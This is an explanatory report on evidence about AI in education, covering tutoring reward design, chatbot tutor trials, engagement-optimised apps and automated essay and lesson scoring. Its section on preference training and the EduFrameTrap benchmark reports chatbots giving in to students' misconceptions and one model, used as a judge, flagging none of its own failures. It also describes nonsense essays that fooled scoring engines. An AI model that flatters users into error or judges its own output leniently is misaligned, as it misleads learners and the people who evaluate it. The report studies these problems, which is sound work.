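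Much depends on what earns the reward. One program learned to minimise the time pupils spent on each problem. It succeeded, but an objective like that also favours problems that are quick and teach little. For the bias of a plain count of correct answers towards easy problems, *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) proposes a repair, in which a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one earns more the harder the problem. If a pupil's proficiency is x and a problem's difficulty is a, the expected reward is

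(a − a_min) × σ(x − a),

where a_min is the difficulty of the easiest problem and σ(x − a), equal to 1/(1 + e^(a − x)), is the chance of a correct answer.

If problems range in difficulty from 0 to 3, a pupil with x = 2 has an 88 per cent chance of solving the easiest, so a program that counts correct answers would give her only those. The weighted reward averages 0 for the easiest problems, 0.73 at level 1, 1.00 at level 2 and 0.81 at level 3. A program that maximises this reward would therefore give her level 2 problems, which she solves half the time.

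That closes one loophole. The reward still comes from correct answers, and the paper acknowledges that it does not directly measure learning gains. If a pupil can get answers from a chatbot, her apparent proficiency rises and the program gives her harder and harder problems that she isn't solving herself.

Tutoring systems can instead be rewarded for how much learners improve. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* describes a system by Bassen and colleagues whose reward was a learner's score on a test after the course minus their score on a test before it. This reward arrives only once per learner, after the system has made dozens of choices, and gives little indication of which choices helped. Adak and colleagues see the same trade-off in chatbot tutors. Frequent rewards are easy to learn from but also easy to exploit, while delayed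 rewards are noisy but track learning more closely.

### A richer estimate of what pupils know

The clearest success for AI sequencing in an ordinary school subject came from a system that still used frequent signals but drew on more than whether answers were right or wrong. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei in 2025. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed to hold back answers until they had made a real effort. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty from four levels.

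Ordinary knowledge tracing would have failed here. Beginners rarely write a working program on the first attempt, often because of a missing bracket, so the record would have been almost all wrong answers and the estimate would never have reached mastery. Chung and colleagues instead described each student's knowledge of a module with three numbers: her starting performance, the highest level she could reach by doing every problem, and her rate of improvement.

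The algorithm cannot observe these numbers, so it keeps a large set of candidate triples, each with a probability. After every problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made, ignoring edits that only changed spacing or corrected typing errors. It also rates her conversation with the chatbot, giving more credit for asking what a variable represents than for asking for the answer. The algorithm then raises the probability of the triples that fit this evidence and lowers the probability of the rest.

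The algorithm picks each problem by generating many possible sequences of difficulty levels for the next few problems and simulating how the student would perform on each. It assigns only the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted performance, then repeats the calculation once she has solved it. Every student still had to complete a minimum number of medium, hard and very hard problems in each module.

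At the end, students sat a written exam without digital devices, and external graders marked it. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

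Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, so a count of finished work would have shown no difference between them. What changed was the effort behind each problem. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, puts it at about three extra minutes per problem. In a statistical analysis, time on the platform accounted for essentially all of the exam gain, although Chung and colleagues warn that time was not something they had randomised. (Time is an engagement measure, and it can mislead badly when an app pursues it for its own sake.)

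This is a strong trial because individual students were randomly assigned, the course lasted five months and students took the exam without AI. The exam also served partly as a delayed test, because students had covered the early modules months before. However, the students had volunteered for an optional course that could help their college applications, and many were highly motivated. The analysis also excluded more than a quarter of the 1,047 participants for reasons that included dropping out and suspected cheating, though dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, a conversion that Chung told The Hechinger Report was "not a perfect estimate".

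The trial compared adaptive sequencing with a fixed order, but did not compare the richer estimate with a cruder one. The evidence that the language model's ratings improved the choice of problems comes from simulations. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the system, because a simpler adaptive rule might have done nearly as well.

### Learning with an ordinary chatbot

In contrast to the Turkish study, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that unrestricted access to AI improved learning. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed some students to use any generative AI tool, with an ordinary ChatGPT account already open, and required the rest to work without AI.

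On an unassisted test straight afterwards, students in the AI group averaged 63.5 per cent and the others 56.3 per cent, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, again without AI, the AI group was still ahead by 3.9 percentage points, or 0.21 standard deviations. Their second essays, also written unaided, were better too. The tests were short, and the immediate gain was modest in absolute terms, at about a third of a question out of five. The design is otherwise good, with proctors to watch for cheating, the same time limit for everyone and a delayed test.

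The chat logs help to explain the result. Of the students who used AI, 61 per cent used it mainly as a tutor, chiefly to ask for explanations, while 9 per cent had it do the work for them. Those who had it do the writing submitted higher-rated essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Students chose how to use the tool, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and the second group was very small. Contractor and Reyes also cite a less favourable result from an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI did substantially worse on an unassisted test.

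*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors in a much larger experiment. The researchers recruited 2,383 participants, mostly students, through the careers platform Handshake to prepare for the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate study. Each participant took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated educational videos, and then took a second test with new questions. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and two extra correct answers. The average gain from AI tutoring was 0.6 percentage points smaller than the gain from human tutoring. This difference met the researchers' criterion for equivalence, but they could not establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone.

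The tutors did not have the questions on the second test, so they could not teach the answers as the Texarkana contractors had, and they were instructed not to speculate about its contents. The experiment was large and participants took the test without help, but they took it in the same session, so it does not measure how much they retained. An hour with a good textbook would also have been a harder comparison than watching unrelated videos. Another limitation is that Handshake's own AI division ran the study.

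### Why some tutors raised learning and others did not

Guardrails only partly explain the evidence. In Turkey, they prevented most of the harm but did not produce a gain. GPTutor's chatbot also had guardrails, while Contractor and Reyes found a gain without them.

A better explanation is whether pupils themselves did the thinking that the later test required. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) gives some of the most direct evidence. The researchers found no detectable benefit from having a language model explain a student's particular mistake rather than giving a generic explanation, and neither kind of explanation reliably taught more than showing the correct answer. Students learned more of the skills they had practised when a tutor questioned them until they reached the answer themselves. The same explanation fits the proof reviewer, which required a draft before commenting, and the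 Taipei algorithm, whose students worked longer on each problem.

Extra time might explain some of this. Students with the questioning tutor spent nearly twice as long practising, and the Taipei students also put in more time. But Contractor and Reyes held the time limit fixed and still found a gain, so time cannot explain all of it. Motivation probably matters too. Their students knew from the start that the task was to learn, that tests would follow and that their payment depended on the results. A pupil who only wants to finish the exercise has little reason to ask for an explanation instead of the answer, or to ask for anything at all. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in which the median pupil messaged the tutor in only 17 per cent of the sessions where she made a mistake.

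The trials also made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In Turkey, the pupils without a chatbot still practised mathematics, so the trial compared AI with ordinary study. The GRE trial compared its tutors with irrelevant videos. In Taipei every student had the chatbot, so the trial tested the order of the problems and cannot show that the chatbot itself taught anybody. Every group in the British trial had help. Only the Turkish, GPTutor and undergraduate experiments compared access to AI with roughly what students would otherwise have done. The Turkish experiment found harm or no gain, the GPTutor experiment found no detectable effect on exams, and the undergraduate experiment found a modest benefit.

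Most developers have less evidence than this about their own tutors. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, for example by having people or other language models rate the tutor's replies. Ten measured whether human learners had learned anything. Only one met the survey's strict criterion for showing that learners retained what they had learned or could apply it to something new.

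## Learning apps and chatbots that optimise use and satisfaction

A company that runs a learning app can see within hours whether a change made people use it more. Finding out whether they learned more takes weeks or months, and someone has to persuade them to sit a test. This is probably the main reason developers optimise engagement measures, which count use in minutes, sessions, messages or consecutive days. Money is another reason, since people who stop opening an app also stop paying for it.

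Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, has published records of 200 million practice reminders, showing whether the learner responded to each within two hours. In *The effects of frequency, duration, and intensity on L2 learning through Duolingo*, Sudina and Plonsky needed proficiency tests to measure how much Spanish or French people gained, and their study had 287 learners.

Duolingo has hundreds of experiments running at any given time. The company also studies how well its courses teach, but Duolingo says such studies "aren't helpful in conducting A/B tests on a daily basis". (An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results.)

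### How Duolingo chooses its reminders

Duolingo used to pick each reminder at random from a pool of pre-written messages. Yancey and Settles (2020), in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, describe the system that replaced random choice. It uses a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses from the same set of messages and gradually favours those that have been followed by a completed lesson.

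The algorithm started with data on about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Each record included the message, some facts about the learner, such as the language she was studying, and whether she then completed a lesson.

A simple success rate would have been misleading, because some messages go only to certain learners. In an invented example, 60 per cent of learners complete a lesson after a message about their "streak wager", a bet on practising every day, and 20 per cent do so after a general message. But only learners who have placed a bet can receive the wager message, and if 62 per cent of them complete a lesson after any other message, the wager message is slightly worse than the alternatives. The algorithm therefore compares each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. The "sleeping" in the paper's title refers to options that are unavailable for some learners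 or on some days.

"Recovering" refers to a message regaining its novelty. An ordinary bandit finds the best option and keeps using it, but a reminder loses its effect when people see it too often. The algorithm therefore lowers the score of any message a learner has seen recently, and this penalty fades with time. Duolingo set the spacing with the same forgetting curve it uses for vocabulary.

In a live test against random choice, the algorithm increased daily users by 0.5 per cent and the retention of new users by 2 per cent. These gains are respectable because years of testing had already improved the pool of messages. In *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, the machine learning engineer vicki writes that the company tracked daily users, lessons completed and the share of people who came back after a given number of days. None of these is a language test, so the experiment could not show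 whether the people who came back learned anything. A completed lesson also earned the same reward whether the learner was new to it or had finished it many times.

vicki argues that the company and the learner want the same thing here, because people who don't practise forget, as happened to vicki's own Italian after a month off. This seems right as far as reminders go. A reminder can bring someone to a lesson but cannot make the lesson worse. The danger is greater when a developer uses the same counts to design the lessons.

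### Counting better use

How much people learn from an app is roughly the time they spend on it multiplied by what they learn per minute. If a new feature increases the time by 10 per cent but cuts learning per minute by more than about 9 per cent, the engagement figure rises and people learn less. Points and streaks can have this effect if learners look for the quickest way to collect them. *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022) analysed Duolingo users' posts about such misuse on the app's forums. The posts are evidence that users notice the problem, but they can't establish how common it is.

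Some developers try to reward users for effort instead of for just opening the app. *Memdora* (2026) describes a flashcard app whose users earn credits for studying for five minutes without a break and for reviewing 100 cards in a day. However, a user could still earn credits by flipping through 100 cards without trying to remember any of them.

Duolingo has a measure called Time Spent Learning Well, a stand-in for teaching quality that it can use in everyday experiments. The company describes the measure as a way to "optimize for learning alongside growth". Duolingo has also put a five-question test inside the app. The company acknowledges that five questions are too few to judge one person's progress, but says the average over many users gives a good estimate of how well the app teaches.

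Increasing use of an app need not conflict with helping people learn. Duolingo reports that after its app began telling learners what they had gained from each level, they studied more, came back more often and moved on to harder exercises. This is the company's own account, and doing harder exercises does not prove learning, but a system optimised only for completed lessons would have had no reason to favour harder ones.

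### More stories read, no better reading

Two American trials show most clearly that engagement can rise when learning does not. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, studied an AI platform that teaches young children to read. They randomly assigned pupils to use it alone or with a human tutor. The tutors encouraged pupils, helped with technical problems and discussed their progress, but did not teach reading. In District A the tutors were staff of an after-school programme. In District B they were middle-school pupils who were good at English.

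Schools were supposed to hold at least two half-hour sessions a week. Pupils working alone could spend the full half hour on the platform, while tutored pupils had about 15 minutes because the tutor spent the rest talking with them.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Pupils working alone who ever used the platform | 61% | 53% |
| Minutes a week, working alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
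| Extra minutes a week with a tutor | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories read a week, working alone | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories a week with a tutor | 0.20 (71% more) | 0.92 (80% more) |
| Effect of a tutor on reading score, in standard deviations | −0.05 | −0.13 |

The rises of 71 and 80 per cent were small in absolute terms because the starting point was so low. In District A, the 71 per cent rise was one extra story every five weeks, and about 22 extra minutes over the whole trial. In District B, the extra time was about 98 minutes. The platform's provider says that pupils typically start to benefit at 30 minutes a week, and almost no group came close to that.

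Neither effect on reading scores was statistically distinguishable from zero. The standard errors imply plausible ranges of about −0.22 to +0.12 in District A and −0.41 to +0.15 in District B, so a small benefit is still possible. The trials also do not show that the platform is useless, since every pupil had access to it and most barely used it. But a vendor could truthfully advertise an 80 per cent rise in engagement from a trial that found no detectable improvement in reading.

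Among pupils working alone, those who used the platform tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education services. Average use therefore gave little information about the pupils who most needed the practice.

### The 5 per cent claim

Low use is common in educational software. *The 5 Percent Problem* (Holt, 2024), an article in Education Next, looked at studies that reported good results for pupils who used online mathematics programs as recommended. *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (Horn, 2024) lists the gains as 0.26 standard deviations for Khan Academy, 0.20 for DreamBox, 0.22 for i-Ready and 0.14 for IXL. In each study, only about 5 per cent of pupils had used the program that much. In Khan Academy's study, which covered 99 school districts, 4.7 per cent of pupils reached the recommended 30 minutes a week, according to Education Next's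 *The Practice Problem*.

The figures establish neither that the programs work nor that only one pupil in twenty benefits. Pupils who practised for 20 minutes a week may also have learned something. If no pupil below the threshold had gained anything, Khan Academy's average effect across all pupils would be close to zero, at about 0.01 standard deviations (0.047 × 0.26).

The gain among the 5 per cent is also doubtful, because nobody assigned them to practise more. Holt notes that they tend to be richer and higher performing. Researchers can adjust for income and earlier scores, but it is much harder to adjust for motivation or for a parent who checks homework.

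A weak correlation between use and progress is enough to produce a gain like Khan Academy's, even if the program teaches nothing. Suppose that motivated pupils both use the program more and make more progress anyway. If use and progress are normally distributed, the top 5 per cent of users average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean for use, and the other 95 per cent average 0.11 below it. With a correlation of r between use and progress, the heavy users will be ahead of everyone else in progress by 2.17r standard deviations. A correlation of 0.12 therefore gives a gap of 0.26 standard deviations.

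The real effect may still be positive. Carnegie Mellon researcher Ken Koedinger, cited in Education Next, says there is solid evidence that the amount of practice directly affects learning. Selection could also hide a benefit if teachers give extra sessions to pupils who are falling behind. To find out, researchers need to assign access or encouragement at random and then compare everyone assigned, including those who never log in, as Robinson and colleagues did.

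Holt's article also suggests that a program's scoring can discourage pupils from using its help. One program offered explanatory videos, but few pupils ever watched one. The program counted watching a video as a hint and deducted points, which could force a pupil to start the problem set again.

### Why preference training rewards agreement

Chatbot developers often optimise satisfaction more directly than app developers do. In preference training, people choose the reply they prefer from each pair. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. The model gives each reply a score r so that the probability of someone preferring reply A to reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the S-shaped function from the problem-choosing formula above. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

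Suppose a pupil insists on a mistake, and people prefer a reply that agrees with her to one that corrects her in 60 per cent of comparisons. The agreeable reply's reward score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard theory, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 58. A chatbot that was equally likely to give either reply before training would afterwards agree with the mistaken pupil 98 per cent of the time.

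Real training is less extreme, partly because developers also reward accuracy. But the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable.

### Testing tutors under pressure

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark that measures how often chatbots give in to a mistaken student. In each short scripted conversation, the student states a misconception, the chatbot replies, the student presses it to agree, and the chatbot gives a second reply, which is the only one scored.

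The student applies one of three kinds of pressure. She may appeal to authority by saying that her notes agree with her, ask the chatbot not to tell her she is wrong, or defend the mistake with advanced ideas that do not belong in the lesson, such as relativity in introductory mechanics. Kasneci and Kasneci used language models to prepare 360 misconceptions across six subjects, and combined each with every kind of pressure and three levels of confidence. This produced 3,240 conversations, and they kept 2,268 for the main test, which they ran on two models from late 2025.

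| Pressure on the chatbot | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to be told she is wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Misplaced advanced ideas | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| All conversations | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The models' overall rates are almost identical, but their weaknesses differ. A school that tested both models only with misplaced jargon would have chosen GPT-5.2, and one that tested them only with emotional appeals would have chosen Claude. Claude gave in to misplaced ideas most often, 27 per cent of the time, when the student was least sure of herself, so more confident students were not consistently harder to correct.

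The rates depend heavily on who does the marking. The same two models also judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own, while Claude flagged 14.1 per cent of them. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and decided that 520 were failures. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and decided that 10 were failures. If a tenth of all such passes were failures, the overall rate would be nearer 23 per cent than 14. A developer who used a language model to screen out excessive agreement could therefore miss much of it.

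Some teachers would object that tact is part of teaching. Blunt correction can make a learner give up, and a tutor may have good reason to follow the conventions in a teacher's notes. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this, and count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or substantially blurs the misconception. The disagreements between judges suggest that this is hard to decide in practice.

EduFrameTrap is good evidence that two leading chatbots sometimes abandon a correction they should make. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because it does not compare them with models that had not gone through preference training. It scores only the last reply, so the rates do not distinguish a chatbot that gave in from one that was wrong from the start. No students took part, so harm to learning is plausible but unmeasured.

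### Hints that students like less

*Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports two small randomised trials in an online programming course at the University of Michigan. Students who got stuck could ask for a hint written by GPT-4 and rate it as helpful or unhelpful. Some also got a question meant to make them think about their problem.

In the May 2024 trial, students who got the question before the hint rated 54 per cent of hints as helpful, compared with 61 per cent among students who got no question. The trial had only 34 students, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

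In August 2024, every student got a question before the hint. One group had to say only what the bug might be, while the other also had to say how it affected the program and how to fix it. The second group was more likely to suggest a solution and rated the hints significantly lower. Both groups were about equally likely to succeed on their next attempt at the problem.

Choi and colleagues conclude that optimising for satisfaction can undermine deeper learning. Their results support this, but less strongly than the conclusion suggests. Students who have to propose a fix will naturally propose more fixes. The system also used these students' answers to write their hints, so the two groups may have received hints of different quality. The statistical test treated 381 ratings as independent although only 64 students had used the hints, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

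Above all, the trials did not measure long-term learning. The best evidence that the extra reflection was worthwhile comes from an earlier experiment, in which students who reflected on their work did better on both immediate and delayed tests. If reflection also improved long-term learning in these trials, a developer who chose the higher-rated version would have chosen the worse one, and the students' immediate success would not have revealed the mistake.

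### When more use is worth pursuing

The main problem with many learning products is that some pupils never open them, and so can't learn from them. In the Taipei programming course, extra time on the platform statistically accounted for nearly all of the exam gain. The GRE trial avoided this problem by giving each participant a fixed hour of tutoring, which an ordinary school can't always do.

Better teaching can also bring people back to an app. *Large-scale randomized experiment reveals machine learning helps people learn and remember more* (2020) tested an algorithm that chose which questions learners should review in an app to help them remember the answers. By the paper's estimates, a typical learner retained a typical answer at least 67 per cent longer. Learners were also about 51 per cent more likely to return to the app within four to seven days than those who got random questions.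 But a rule based on question difficulty raised the return rate by 47 per cent, so the two methods would have been barely distinguishable by return rate alone.

Use is a sound intermediate aim when too little practice is holding pupils back and the extra practice teaches them something. A school can check its logs to see whether pupils are practising too little. Finding out whether extra practice teaches them anything requires a randomised trial with an unassisted test, preferably a delayed one. The trial also has to cover the kind of use the developer wants to increase. For example, evidence that 30 minutes of new problems helps pupils does not justify a feature that adds 10 minutes of easy revision to protect a streak.

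The aim also needs a stopping point. A daily streak has no natural end and, as in Marklund and colleagues' model, credit for each step can keep a system from reaching the goal. A developer can reduce this risk by giving no credit for repeating work a pupil still remembers, and by counting a pupil who masters the course and leaves as a success instead of a lost user.

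## Machine scoring of essays and lessons

An unassisted test can show whether software taught pupils anything, but only if the marking is accurate. Marking essays by hand is slow and expensive, and some American states now use a program to mark most of them. Researchers and developers also use language models to rate teaching, including teaching by AI tutors. They often judge these scoring programs by how closely their scores agree with those of human raters.

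### How a program learns to mark essays

Ellis Page developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s and was frank about its use of proxies. A computer could not measure how well a pupil chose her words, but it could count the words that were not on a list of common words, and pupils with better diction probably use more uncommon words. The writing researcher Les Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that the field has hardly moved beyond this idea.

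His main example is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses to score essays in exams such as the GRE. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, explain how it works. The program measures features of an essay, including grammatical errors, sentence variety, word rarity and word length. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The developers choose the weights that bring the program's scores closest to the labels, which are marks that people gave to a large set of past essays.

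Suppose, with invented figures, that the best fit is

score = 1 + 0.005 × (number of words) + 5 × (share of rare words).

Suppose a formula scores essays only on their length and their share of rare words. A 300-word essay in which 10 per cent of the words are rare gets a 3. The formula may agree well with human markers, since pupils who write well under time pressure tend to write more and to have larger vocabularies. But it does not measure whether the essay makes sense, so 600 words of gibberish get 5.5 if 30 per cent of them are rare. An engine built on a language model can pick up much more than length and vocabulary, but if its developers fit it to human marks, it is still trained to predict those marks.

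Developers often present agreement with human marks as evidence that a score is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. CoGrader announced in a press release carried by EdTech Chronicle, *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026), that its program came within one point of the official score on 98.3 per cent of 1,764 answers from Texas school tests. The strength of this evidence depends on the scale. If markers use a scale from 0 to 3 and give the top mark to 5 per cent of essays, a program that gives every essay a 1 will be within one point of the markers' score 95 per cent of the time.

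Exact agreement would be more impressive, but it would still measure performance on ordinary essays. If one pupil in a thousand wrote to suit the program's scoring, the program could misjudge all of those essays and the agreement rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. More pupils have a reason to write this way once they know that a program will mark their work.

### Nonsense essays and the reply from ETS

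In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and generates an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. One of its essays includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." They based the program largely on published descriptions of e-rater's features and finished it in four weeks, meeting weekly.

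Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Length seems to have helped, since 14 of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Three other scoring programs also gave BABEL essays high marks.

ETS's own tests confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. Cahill and colleagues generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam topics, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. None of the essays triggered e-rater's existing warning flags for suspicious essays. A 2016 version with new measures of coherence and grammar lowered some of the scores, but they were still far higher than the essays deserved.

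The researchers then trained a second program to recognise BABEL essays from the same features. It made no mistakes on the test set, largely because the rarity of the vocabulary was far outside the range of real essays. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90. Human markers had given all but one of these the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score. (The paper's summary gives 76, which is the count for one of the five exam tasks.)

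Perelman replied that the detector addressed a problem that did not exist, because no candidate can run BABEL in an exam. But candidates can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, and he doubts that the detector would catch them. ETS researchers had tested the effect of rare words by replacing up to 5 per cent of the words in real GRE essays with rarer synonyms, and between 80 and 90 per cent of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5 per cent is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

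Results from real exams are more worrying than those from gibberish essays. On one GRE task, e-rater scored candidates from mainland China over half a point higher, on average, than human markers did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be responsible, because candidates who memorise long passages produce well-structured text that a person may recognise as somewhat off topic. If so, this was an adversarial Goodhart effect. Another possible reason, according to Perelman, is that e-rater misses many errors in the use of "a" and "the". E-rater also scored African American candidates lower than human markers did, and a good overall rate of agreement can hide such differences between groups.

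In its high-stakes exams, ETS typically discarded e-rater's score if it was far from a human marker's and sent the essay to a second person. That safeguard requires a person to mark every essay, which is the expense school systems are trying to avoid.

### State tests in Texas

In 2023 Texas redesigned STAAR, its state school test, to include six to seven times as many written answers as before. Marking them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to the Texas Education Agency. Since December 2023 an automated engine has marked the answers first. People then mark about a quarter of them, including some that the engine flags as uncertain.

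The Austin Chronicle reports that the agency trained the engine on 3,000 human-scored essays and hired almost 10,000 fewer markers in 2024 than in 2023. The agency says the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT. Staff compare its scores with human scores throughout the marking period, and the agency says it stops and reprograms the engine if they differ too much.

The early results alarmed schools. In Dallas, the share of fifth-graders who got zero on the long written answer rose from 25 to 49 per cent in a year, according to the television station WFAA. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from a regional service centre for Texas schools, says the zeros were correct because pupils went off topic or did not answer the question. The totals do not show whether this is true, since worse answers and a harsher marker would both produce more zeros.

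Texas school districts can ask for a person to mark an answer again. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that rescoring requests for reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 reviewers raised more than 13,300 scores, or about one for every five requests. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of all written answers on the reading tests changed score, but this figure does not measure the error rate, because reviewers saw only the answers that districts queried, and districts have little reason to query a mark that is too high.

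People had given the original mark in 42 per cent of the corrected cases, although they mark only about a quarter of all answers. The corrections are therefore poor evidence that the engine is less accurate than the people it replaced. They do not prove that people are worse markers either, because the engine sends difficult cases to people and the districts decide what to query.

Texas has had other marking errors that did not involve the engine. The Texas Tribune (2018) reported that dozens of essays in the Lewisville district wrongly received zeros in 2016. In 2026 a routine review gave about 27,200 pupils extra credit for short typed answers that did not fit the original marking rules. Reviewers could decide, for example, to accept "ferst" for "first". The Texas Tribune reports that the engine had marked none of these answers.

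Small errors matter in Texas because the state uses STAAR results to grade schools from A to F, and repeated failing grades can lead to a state takeover. After human markers rescored tests from Arlington, 38 schools there received higher scores, and some rose by a whole letter grade.

Schools also have a reason to prepare pupils for the new scoring engine. Sarah Walker, who teaches English in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that some teachers use AI to score pupils' writing, and that she thinks she did too for one practice essay, because "this is who's going to be your evaluator". One teacher's account cannot show that pupils now write differently. But if they did adapt to the engine, its agreement with human scorers on older essays would be a worse guide to its accuracy.

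### How a teacher found the Massachusetts errors

Massachusetts had considered automated scoring since 2018, partly to get results to schools faster. Its system scores essays by comparing them with examples scored by people, and people re-mark 10 per cent of the essays as a check. In 2025 a technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in 145 districts, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The errors came from this fault rather than from the choice of proxy.

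In mid-July, when districts can query their preliminary results, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed three essays that did not seem to match their scores. Two of the scores were off by one or two points. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and a district official who marked it again gave it a 6. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state says the problem was resolved by early August.

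The agreement rate would have been a poor way to detect the errors. A random sample of 75,000 essays, a tenth of the total, would include about 140 with faulty scores. Even if all 140 scores disagreed with the human mark, the overall rate would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. A teacher who reads a good essay marked zero, however, can see the error at once.

### Language models as judges of lessons

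So far the standard has been agreement with human marks. But a program could agree perfectly with expert judges and still be of little use if their ratings do not reflect what pupils learn. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) tested language models against both expert ratings and pupils' learning. Sixteen models rated transcripts of mathematics lessons from fourth- and fifth-grade classes in four American school districts. Each model was given three prompts: basic instructions, a request to reason step by step, and instructions with more detail about the rating scale.

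Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. The researchers also had a value-added measure for each teacher, which estimates the teacher's effect on test gains. It compares how much the teacher's pupils improved over a year with how much their earlier scores, classmates and circumstances would predict.

Hardy and Kim compared two sets of ratings by looking at pairs of lessons. A pair agrees if the model gives the higher rating to the lesson whose teacher has the higher value-added measure. Kendall's τ, leaving ties aside, is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. A τ of 0.1 means 55 per cent of pairs agree and 45 per cent disagree, and a negative τ means the ratings tend to put lessons in the wrong order.

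The models' ratings were more similar to one another than to the experts'. Each model's ratings of different aspects of a lesson were also more strongly correlated than the experts' were, which suggests that the models relied on a general impression of good teaching.

Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not match pupils' learning any better, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to it. Some smaller or older models matched learning slightly better but agreed less with the experts. This was probably luck, since their ratings often seemed to depend on superficial features that happened to go with higher gains in this sample, rather than on the rating instructions. Models designed to reason at length did no better on either measure.

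Averaging the ratings of several models removes errors only when they differ from model to model, and the models Hardy and Kim tested shared some of theirs. They tried giving more weight to models that scored well on a test of teaching knowledge, and separately tried using only the ratings on which three models agreed. With both methods, the ratings often agreed less with pupils' learning, especially the ratings of how teachers managed behaviour and dealt with pupils' mistakes.

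### How much a better model or prompt would help

Hardy and Kim also measured how much of the misalignment error depended on the choice of model and prompt. They calculated the error as the squared gap between each rating and the teacher's value-added measure, with both on a standard scale, and divided its variation among the parts of the experiment. The model alone accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation, the prompt for 2 per cent, and particular combinations of the two for another 2 per cent. They conclude that model and prompt choice reliably explained only about 15 per cent of the misalignment error.

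Much of the other 85 per cent also differed between models, because it came from how a particular model handled a particular lesson. This includes 19 per cent that also depended on which aspect of teaching the model was rating. A different model might therefore do better on some lessons, but a school could not count on the improvement carrying over to new ones. The estimates are also uncertain, and the plausible range for the prompt alone is 0 to 58 per cent.

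Hardy and Kim suspect that much of the problem comes from the models' shared training on internet text, because such text contains almost no real talk from primary classrooms. Their explanation is plausible, but dividing up the error cannot show what caused it.

### The limits of value-added measures

Value-added measures are noisy. Hardy and Kim compare the accuracy of these measures to that of predicting a baseball pitcher's results from one year to the next. Each measure also covers a year of teaching, while a rating covers a short part of one lesson. Even the experts' ratings were only weakly related to the value-added measures.

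| Aspect of teaching | Experts' τ with value-added measures | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Managing behaviour | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Classroom dialogue | 0.02 | 51% |
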